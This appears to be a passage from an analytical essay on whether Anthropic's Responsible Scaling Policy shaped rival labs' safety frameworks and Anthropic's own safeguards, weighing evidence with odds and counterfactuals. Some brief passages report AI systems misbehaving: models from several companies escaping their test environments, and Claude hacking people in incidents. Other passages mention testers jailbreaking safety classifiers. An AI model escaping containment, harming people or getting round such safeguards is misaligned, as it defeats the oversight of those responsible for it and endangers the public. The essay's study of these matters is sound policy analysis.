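OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both have counterparts to most of these. METR also thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Anthropic already had one, so METR expected at least one more lab to follow. It may have known which labs were working on one, since it had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI months earlier.

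The most useful missing evidence is a list of whom METR consulted and when. In a footnote, METR named a UK minister, a Californian state senator and Anthropic as having discussed responsible scaling in public, but it didn't say which other labs it had spoken to in private. If METR was already helping OpenAI draft a policy before 19 September, Anthropic's RSP can't have prompted that work.

### Traces of government pressure

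The UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, began formal engagement for the Bletchley summit in early September, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That month she also asked the leading labs to set out their policies in several areas of safety. The first of the nine areas in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is "responsible capability scaling", which is close to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The government and DeepMind date the request only to September, so it may have reached the labs before or after Anthropic's policy came out.

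Labs acted around official deadlines, as we would expect if governments were responsible. OpenAI first described its coming framework in its reply to the UK, and later presented the finished version as one way of meeting the commitments it had made to the White House in July. DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened and planned to discuss it there (Semafor, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*). One reader, disappointed by the short document, hoped in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had simply been rushing to get something out in time. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that DeepMind was following the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British government's term, and doesn't mention Anthropic.

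But the UK's request can't have been enough on its own. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft also answered it, but they described their existing practices, and none of them published a framework like Anthropic's that year.

The dates also rule out the Seoul summit promises as a cause of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which came five months earlier. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI published before the Paris summit in February 2025, nonetheless lists the framework under progress on the promises the company made at Bletchley and Seoul. Seoul's influence on DeepMind is harder to rule out, because governments and companies negotiate such promises in advance, and DeepMind surely knew in early May what it would be signing.

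### Traces of earlier plans

Both labs had been doing related work before anyone published an RSP. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI said the board had some features often associated with RSPs, including a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. But the board didn't decide whether to train a model, which an RSP covers.

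Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, had worked full-time at the company for about six months when it announced the team, according to DIGIT, so he joined well before the RSP. But we don't know that OpenAI hired him for this job, and there are signs that the plan was still at an early stage in October. OpenAI apparently hadn't settled on a name for the planned policy, which it called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, its announcement of the team, and a Preparedness Framework in its statement for the summit.

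DeepMind's plans look more developed. Google DeepMind (2023) told the UK that it was building tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity, manipulation and autonomous replication. It was also exploring a system that would sort models into risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. DeepMind would assign a model's first category before training, watch during training for signs that the model was exceeding its predicted performance, and relax the safeguards afterwards only if an expert committee agreed. That is a fairly detailed scheme to produce within five weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy, which suggests that DeepMind may have started work earlier.

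A draft of either lab's framework from before 19 September 2023 would be strong evidence that the lab already had plans for one. If the labs searched their files and found nothing resembling a framework from before that date, earlier plans would be much less plausible.

### What the interested parties claim

The UK government, like Anthropic, claims credit for the safety policies that AI companies published in autumn 2023. After the Bletchley summit, a minister told the House of Commons, "We secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies," ensuring transparency and "a race to the top" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). So the government and Anthropic each say they started a race to the top among AI companies in about the same period.

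The minister and Anthropic both have an interest in saying so. The minister was defending the value of a summit. Anthropic was announcing that it would loosen the RSP, which is easier to justify if the old version had achieved its purpose. Anthropic does know things that outsiders don't, such as what employees of other labs told its staff, but it would probably have claimed influence whether or not it had any. If it had a 90% chance of making the claim when true and a 75% chance when false, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the claim barely changes the odds.

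Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, give a more detached view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and that many of them modelled theirs on the RSP. They don't name those companies or say how they know this. Stelling and colleagues describe the same number of frameworks, 12, as having followed the Seoul summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all published theirs before it.

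### An illustrative calculation

We can roughly estimate the odds of imitation in OpenAI's case, where "imitation" means that the RSP was one of OpenAI's reasons for adopting a framework. Suppose we start with odds of 1:1. The probabilities below are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of adopting a framework as quickly as it did if it was imitating Anthropic, and a 50% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so even odds that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic would rise to 1.6:1, a probability of about 62%.

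Next we search OpenAI's internal records for a document that names the RSP as a reason for the framework. Say that such a document is 30% likely to exist if there was imitation, because people often don't record their motives, and 5% likely otherwise, because a manager might mention a competitor merely to win an argument. If we find the document, the ratio is 0.3/0.05 = 6, and

1.6 × 6 = 9.6, or a probability of about 91%.

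If we search everything and find nothing, the ratio is 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, and

1.6 × 0.74 ≈ 1.18, or a probability of about 54%.

Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability only from 62% to 54%. If we could see only half of the relevant records, and so had half the chance of finding the document, finding nothing would lower it only to 58%.

The 50% chance of such quick adoption without imitation affects the result more than any other number here. It is so high because the White House commitments, the Bletchley summit and METR's efforts all gave OpenAI reasons to act that autumn whatever Anthropic did. Without them, the chance might have been 10%. The timing alone would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability of imitation to 89% without any search. Anthropic published at a time when its influence would be very hard to distinguish from these other pressures.

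Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether there was imitation. If a lab in a hurry keeps worse records, for example, the two aren't independent, and the result will be somewhat inaccurate.

### When several causes are each enough

Even if we found the document and were sure that OpenAI's managers had acted because of the RSP, we wouldn't know that the RSP made a difference.

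OpenAI's adoption of a framework may have been overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. If OpenAI would have published one that winter anyway, to satisfy governments or because METR had persuaded it, then the RSP had no causal effect on whether OpenAI adopted one, even if every manager involved was thinking about Anthropic. Similarly, if two colleagues each remind you about a meeting you would otherwise have missed, the first reminder may be why you went, but the second would have been enough.

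The same reasoning applies to the other causes. If only METR or only the summit had been absent, OpenAI might still have had a framework by the end of the year, but if all the causes had been absent, it might have had none. We therefore can't measure the causes by removing each one separately and adding up the results, because the total would be zero even though OpenAI did adopt a framework.

Two causes can also both be necessary. Perhaps OpenAI agreed to the UK's request only because there was already a policy that a company could accept, and the policy spread only because a government was asking. In that case, there would have been no framework if either had been missing, and both Anthropic and the minister can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without them.

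Anthropic may also have influenced other labs indirectly. When the companies' replies came out in October, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as something that several companies were "already putting into action". If officials had the RSP in mind when they wrote their guidance, and DeepMind then followed the guidance, Anthropic influenced DeepMind through the British government. Similarly, some of Anthropic's influence was really METR's, passed on through the RSP. Early drafts of the guidance would help show whether the government took ideas from Anthropic or Anthropic took them from the government.

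Rival explanations in process tracing often don't exclude one another. Collier's addendum recommends the work of Sherry Zaks, who describes three relationships they can have besides mutual exclusivity. For example, evidence that METR persuaded OpenAI to adopt a similar policy does little to rule out Anthropic's influence. The detective story is a misleading analogy here because Holmes can clear one suspect by convicting another.

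The RSP may have led OpenAI and DeepMind to publish their frameworks earlier, even if they would have published them eventually without it. The Seoul promises committed both labs to publishing frameworks by February 2025. If the labs would have made and kept those promises without the RSP, it brought OpenAI's framework forward by at most 14 months and DeepMind's by at most nine. If the Seoul promises were modelled on Anthropic's example, these limits don't apply.

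### From promises to law

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed that before the Paris summit they would publish what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. According to the UK Government's announcement, they also agreed that in the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Meta is the clearest case of a lab that responded to this deadline. By the end of 2023 it had Anthropic's and OpenAI's examples and a request from the UK, but it didn't publish a framework until a week before the Paris summit. It's possible that Meta's staff borrowed heavily from the RSP once they had to write something, but it seems unlikely that Anthropic's example prompted them to write it. Stelling and colleagues count only twelve companies with frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen that originally promised one hadn't published it.

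Since then, laws in California and the EU have made this kind of evidence much harder to interpret, because a company that publishes a framework there today may only be complying with them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically to meet the Californian and European requirements, and kept its older Preparedness Framework. It would presumably have written the newer document whatever it thought of Anthropic.

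But if the RSP helped bring about the laws, every framework that companies write to comply with them is partly an effect of the RSP. Anthropic claims only to have helped inform the laws, but Williams and Freund call the voluntary frameworks a foundation for the regulation. METR already hoped in 2023 that voluntary RSPs would serve as a testbed for rules that governments could adopt later. The RSP's influence on SB 53 should be easier to trace than its influence on OpenAI, because legislatures keep bill drafts, hearing records and lobbying disclosures, and much of this is public, though nobody could credit the law to Anthropic alone.

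### Embedded evaluators

A similar sequence occurred in 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access much like that of its own employees, so that they could assess its safety from the inside. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

A gap of one month may be too short for imitation, even though it looks like stronger evidence of it than the three months in 2023. Agreements with four organisations about confidential information take time to negotiate, so OpenAI may well have started before Anthropic announced anything. METR is also on both lists and could have proposed the same arrangement to both companies.

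The most useful evidence would be the date of OpenAI's first serious conversation with any of the four. If it came before OpenAI knew of Anthropic's plans, imitation can't explain why OpenAI wanted embedded assessors, although Anthropic's announcement may still have sped up its plans. If it came in the last two weeks of October, imitation becomes very plausible. At least five organisations know some of these dates and could easily publish them.

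### When rivals did not follow

The evidence so far comes from practices that spread, and any such practice will have one lab that adopted it first and others that adopted it later. We also need cases in which a lab set an example and its rivals ignored it.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, for fear that people would use it for things like disinformation. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and released larger versions in stages until November. Meanwhile, other developers released larger models. Salesforce released the full weights of CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2, in September, and Google released T5, whose largest version was about seven times the size of GPT-2, in October.

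The 2019 example had no government request behind it, no non-profit persuading other labs to follow it, and no deadline. Many researchers also thought the danger was exaggerated. The RSP had more support in all these respects. Two cases can't prove that this support is why other labs followed the RSP, but they weaken the idea that a leading lab's example is usually enough to make others follow.

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 didn't persuade other labs to do the same, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. This is a less fair test of Anthropic's influence, because the company said little publicly about the decision at the time and other labs may not have known about it.

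Rivals can also publish a similar policy but leave out the commitments, which are the difficult part. In a 2024 passage that a reader quotes under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, DeepMind's safety team agreed with critics that its Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, and explained that the science was at an early stage. The reader found this alarming, since DeepMind had promised only to come up with a response plan once a model reached a threshold. DeepMind published its framework within eight months after Anthropic published the RSP, but by then it hadn't made any if-then commitments, which were the point of the RSP.

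To count fairly, researchers would list everything Anthropic has announced and hoped others would copy before checking what happened next. They would then record which rivals adopted each item within, say, a year. They would do the same for similar practices that Anthropic did not champion, because labs adopt some safety measures without following anyone's example. If rivals adopted 40% of the practices on the first list and 35% of those on the second, Anthropic's leadership would look much less impressive than if researchers had counted only the first list.

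The third version of the RSP offers a chance to do this in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to proceed, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. Williams and Freund wrote shortly afterwards that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way, and they hoped others would adopt both. The Roadmap is the better test of Anthropic's influence. Williams and Freund point out that California and the EU already expect companies to provide much of the information in a Risk Report, so a rival that starts publishing one may be doing so because of regulation.

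Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Three companies, including OpenAI, had weakened theirs by July, but OpenAI had started before Anthropic did. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who thought that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Anthropic may therefore have been following OpenAI, or both may have been responding to the same competition. Critics who blame Anthropic for the weaker commitments need the same kinds of evidence that Anthropic needs to claim credit for other labs adopting similar policies.

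## Did the scaling policy change what Anthropic itself did?

The RSP's influence on Anthropic is easier to trace than its influence on OpenAI, where we have to guess what managers at another company knew and why they acted. Anthropic wrote the requirements for its own staff, one official was responsible for carrying them out, and some of those involved have described what happened. The causal chain also has fewer steps to get wrong. If we are 80% sure of each step and the steps are independent, we can be 51% sure of a three-step chain but only 26% sure of a six-step one.

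A remaining confounder is the worry about catastrophe among Anthropic's founders, which made them want a policy and might have led them to build the same safeguards without one. The right comparison is therefore with what the same company would have done without the RSP.

### From a requirement to a working safeguard

Holden Karnofsky makes the strongest case that the policy mattered. He worked with METR on the idea of RSPs in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and led the 2026 revision. Writing for himself, not the company, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says that without "something very much like the RSP", Anthropic's models would now be less resistant to jailbreaks that would let a novice get help with making chemical or biological weapons.

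The requirement came first. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could substantially help someone make such weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for them with four layers:

- controls on who can use a less restricted version of the model
- classifiers, which are AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations in more depth
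- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks

The plan appeared seven months before the safeguards came into force, so Anthropic didn't just build filters and later attribute them to the policy.

Next, researchers had to make the classifiers work. Karnofsky says they prioritized this largely because of pressure from the RSP, though he concedes that their other projects might have been just as valuable.

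Even a good classifier protects people only if a company uses it. Engineers had to build it into the systems that run Claude and keep its running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly stated goal, only some teams would have made the effort, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right.

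The last step was the decision to activate ASL-3 in May 2025, where the wording of the policy mattered. Since October 2024, the RSP had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold. By May, Anthropic could no longer make that case, even though the evidence of danger was also weak. A lab that waited for proof of danger could have done nothing on the same evidence. This is the most persuasive part of his account, because a rule about the burden of proof explains the timing better than a general concern for safety does.

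The policy also made the safeguards harder to weaken. Anthropic wrote a public report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when staff now propose to relax a classifier or grant an exemption, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

### Would Anthropic have built it anyway?

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It switched on safeguards that included automated monitoring of conversations for dangerous biology. OpenAI did this without being bound by Anthropic's RSP, which suggests that Anthropic might have added similar safeguards without it too.

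But OpenAI had its own Preparedness Framework, which required safeguards before it could release such a model. That framework is "something very much like the RSP", so if Karnofsky's claim is right, we would expect OpenAI to build the safeguards too. To test the claim properly, we would need a lab with equally capable models but no such policy, and by 2025 all the leading US labs had published one.

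The comparison is evidence against the stronger claim that only Anthropic's own policy could have produced the safeguards. Without the RSP, Anthropic might have built them a few months later to match OpenAI or satisfy European regulators, in which case the policy led Anthropic to build them sooner.

Having a framework isn't enough either. Google and xAI have both published one, yet FAR.AI's testers cheaply broke the safeguards on their models. This fits Karnofsky's view that RSPs have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously. If he is right, the policy and the employees' values were both necessary, and it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

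Some critics doubt that the safeguards achieve much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated in a reply to Karnofsky that people could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of work, a small obstacle for someone who spends months building a weapon. His main example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's ASL-3 protections didn't cover at the time. One of the testers behind it added that they had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw they reported can no longer be exploited. Karnofsky himself is unsure that the protection was worth the effort, though he could still be right that the RSP caused it.

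He is well placed to know, because he was in meetings that outsiders can't observe. But he also helped invent RSPs and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has personal reasons to believe that the policy worked. His view that the RSP worked mainly through publicly declared goals, not the threat of a pause, needs the most caution. He was arguing for removing that threat, and this view makes the removal look harmless.

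### A mixed result on security

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights better. Karnofsky thinks this prompted a company-wide effort, much of it devoted to limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief would then need longer to copy the large weight files, giving Anthropic more time to notice. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it distracted the company from the many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

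Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data, so the company's main security project wouldn't have been needed to comply with it.

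On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, and called the change minor. It activated ASL-3 eight days later. The requirement had made Anthropic work harder on security, but the company also loosened the requirement as the deadline approached.

### Pressure to find models safe

The next level of safeguards was much more demanding. Karnofsky says people generally understood it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

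Concluding that a model had crossed the relevant threshold would therefore have meant telling the company to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but someone under that pressure may not be able to tell whether it affected them.

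In February 2026, two weeks before it revised the RSP, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

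It was practical for Anthropic to write a report without being sure it was necessary, and to activate ASL-3 in 2025 without proof of danger. A pause of several years would have been much harder. The policy therefore encouraged caution when the required response was practical, but wishful thinking when it wasn't. Karnofsky concludes that such policies work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets.

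### Removing the commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The new version keeps the ASL-3 protections and adds the Roadmap and regular Risk Reports.

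Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, which both depend on what its competitors are doing and involve models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

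Removing part of a policy can show whether that part had any effect, but this removal is hard to interpret. Anthropic added new obligations at the same time, and the old policy already allowed an exception. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without adequate ones. Amodei has also said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models that February, so its policy and its competitive position changed at about the same time.

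Still, people on each side had made predictions. If the threat of a pause had been keeping Anthropic careful, the company should have become less willing to delay once the threat was gone. Mowshowitz expected it to release models almost regardless of its safeguards, unless doing so was obviously a terrible idea. He promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so, he would publicly admit he was wrong.

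Karnofsky expected the new policy to work about as well as the old one, or better. Missing a public goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against staff in performance reviews. But he doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He also thought that, in the current political climate, a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded" and encourage its rivals.

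Habryka had argued for years that Anthropic would change its most ambitious security requirements before it had to meet them. If he was right that the company would never have let the old commitment stop it, removing the commitment should have made little difference.

### The delays that followed

The old commitment had never led Anthropic to announce a pause. One employee had predicted a substantial chance that it eventually would, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz notes that the market's estimate was about 0% by April 2026. Anthropic announced several delays over the rest of the year, when it no longer had the commitment.

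The first involved its Mythos-class models, which the company had in February but didn't make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Constantin reports. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

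This delay is weaker evidence about the dropped commitment than it seems. The 2026 policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for hacking. The previous version listed cyberattacks only among the abilities that needed further investigation. Under either version, Mythos's hacking ability would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing it in February.

The second delay is a better test, because the old commitment covered training as well as release. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that no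 incident had prompted the decision, and StanislavKrym quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse, and it limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones.

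It is debatable whether this amounts to the long and costly pause Mowshowitz had in mind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the announcement but estimates the delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he is almost speechless at how inadequate the 14-day wait is.

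The six weeks may not even have slowed Anthropic down. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. A training plan written before the decision would largely settle the question.

### Why delay without a rule?

Anthropic delayed without the old rule. The simplest conclusion is that the rule was unnecessary, but it may have helped Anthropic develop the ability to act without it. By 2026 Anthropic had working classifiers, an official in charge of the policy, and teams used to cooperating on safeguards. Karnofsky describes the work on jailbreaks as building "muscles" that could be useful against worse dangers. Removing a rule shows only which of its effects depended on it still being in force. We also don't know what the old rule would have required in November, and it might have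 demanded a much longer pause.

Another explanation is that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about safety. The delay fits *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which had already argued in September that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Mowshowitz had written in April that he was more hopeful about labs taking a stand now than about their promises to take one later.

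The delay may also have suited the company. Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. The price is weak evidence, though, because rumours also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company could afford to wait, having begun trading eleven days before the announcement after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also had commercial reasons to protect its weights anyway.

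CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, gives a less flattering version of the explanation from values. It argues that Anthropic's conduct shows a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which would make a delay part of the racing strategy.

Anthropic was also under intense outside pressure that month. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a midterm election had revealed a broad backlash against AI. Over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments. Amodei had called for slowing down in September, so the protests and the statement can't have given him the idea, but they could still have affected when Anthropic acted and how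 much it did.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Amodei may have wanted a delay for months, found it affordable after the share sale, and announced it when criticism was at its worst. Looking at delays the public didn't know about would help separate these motives. Outsiders might never have learned that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a model, so the company is unlikely to have done it for praise. But we know about it only because Amodei later mentioned it in an essay defending his strategy.

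### What costly decisions can show

In his October reply to Nathan Calvin's criticisms, Amodei offered nine decisions as evidence of Anthropic's motives. The first column below lists them as Mowshowitz summarises them. The second is speculation about another motive the company might have had for each.

| Decision | Possible other motive |
|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | The law binds competitors too |
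| Very strict biological filters | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Delaying Mythos | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Influence over future laws |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Approval from staff and customers |
| Supporting export controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Making Claude harder to copy |
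| Publishing extensive safety reports | Attracting cautious customers |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill before selling shares |

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't easily see.

A costly decision is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to make it. Suppose a company that cares about safety would refuse a lucrative contract 60% of the time, and a company that only wants to look good would refuse it 10% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by 6. But if refusing also attracts customers, the insincere company might refuse 40% of the time, and a refusal would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The relevant cost is therefore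 what the company expected to lose minus what it expected to gain.

Amodei picked nine decisions that made Anthropic look good, in reply to Calvin, a critic who had picked nine that made it look bad. One of Calvin's examples was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked people. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Another example was a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei accepted some blame for the letter but defended the framework. To judge the company's motives fairly, we would want to see every recent decision in which safety conflicted with revenue, including those that neither man mentioned.

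Anthropic gave up revenue and its lead by delaying Mythos, but even a sincere sacrifice may achieve nothing. The benefit depended on what hackers would have done with the model between February and June, and on how many flaws Anthropic's partners helped to fix in those months. If a rival had released an equally capable model in March, the delay would have protected fewer people and Anthropic would have lost more customers.

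Measures that place little burden on a lab can also achieve a lot. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He has found that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so a practice that wouldn't is more likely to become law. In his November essay, Amodei says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, these conversations, which take almost no effort, may have influenced other labs more than some of the nine sacrifices did.

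Amodei's evidence of sincerity also makes it harder to credit the RSP. If Anthropic's leaders care enough about safety to give up months of their lead when no rule requires it, they would probably have built some of the same safeguards without a policy. The RSP is most likely to have made a difference where good intentions weren't enough, as with the jailbreak classifiers, which needed many busy teams to work towards the same goal.

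## What would have happened if the safety-focused lab had not existed?

The RSP is one policy at a company that already existed. Critics who accuse Anthropic of speeding up AI object to the company itself, so testing their claim means imagining a history in which nobody founded it. People can easily invent a history that supports what they already believe, so political scientists have developed rules that make this harder.

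### Rules for rewriting history

A historian who blames the First World War on the generals' faith in attacking first implies that the war would have been smaller, or would not have happened, if the generals had trusted in defence. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers with only a few cases should state openly what they think would have happened otherwise, and defend it. If they don't, readers can't judge the causal claim, because most of the argument is missing.

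*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) lists six standards for a good counterfactual, four of which are especially useful when the counterfactual is about an AI lab. One is that the imagined change must be clear. "If Anthropic had been more responsible" could mean almost anything, but "if Anthropic's founders had not started a company in 2021" specifies what changes and when.

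The counterfactual should also change as little of the past as possible. Supposing that seven people made a different career choice keeps the history close to our own. We would learn little about Anthropic by supposing that nobody in 2021 wanted to build large language models, because that would mean changing the beliefs of thousands of people.

The assumptions behind a counterfactual must be compatible with each other, or "cotenable", as philosophers call it. In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel estimated that without railways, US output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower, because boats and wagons could have carried most of the freight. He also suggested that engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build motor vehicles that early could also have built railways.

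A claim about what would have happened without the lab should have implications that we can check. For example, if competition from Anthropic made Google hurry, we would expect Google's managers to have mentioned Anthropic when they raised budgets or brought release dates forward.

### Would someone else have done it?

A lab's absence matters less if someone else could easily have taken its place. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once the necessary earlier work exists, somebody is likely to take the next step.

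In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had others, because researchers usually drop their work when they learn that someone has beaten them to it. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he examined in detail, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

We can use those counts to estimate roughly how replaceable a discoverer was. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree, with blindfolded pickers reaching for them at random. If an average of *m* pickers reach for each apple, the number reaching for any one apple follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of apples with three pickers to apples with two is *m*/3. In Merton's data that ratio is 51/179, so *m* is about 0.85. If we then remove one picker, the chance that at least one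 other was reaching for the same apple is

1 − e⁻ᵐ = 1 − e⁻⁰·⁸⁵ ≈ 57%.

This figure is very rough. Merton's cases weren't a random sample, researchers don't pick their problems at random, and the replacement might have come ten years later. The figure also depends heavily on how many people are looking. The chance of a replacement is 95% if *m* is 3 but 39% if *m* is 0.5. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so a defender of Anthropic can consistently believe that others would soon have matched its advances in capability but not its safety research.

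AI labs sometimes make similar discoveries within a few years of each other. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers, including several future founders of Anthropic, published scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as its developers add data, computing power and size. A team at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had published similar patterns in 2017. But Baidu didn't go on to build a model like GPT-3, as OpenAI did, so discovering that bigger models would be better was apparently easier than deciding to spend millions of dollars on one.

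### A counterweight to Google

Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, show how its founders thought about this question in 2015. That May, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In November, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, so that the new organisation wouldn't sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. A few months later, he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

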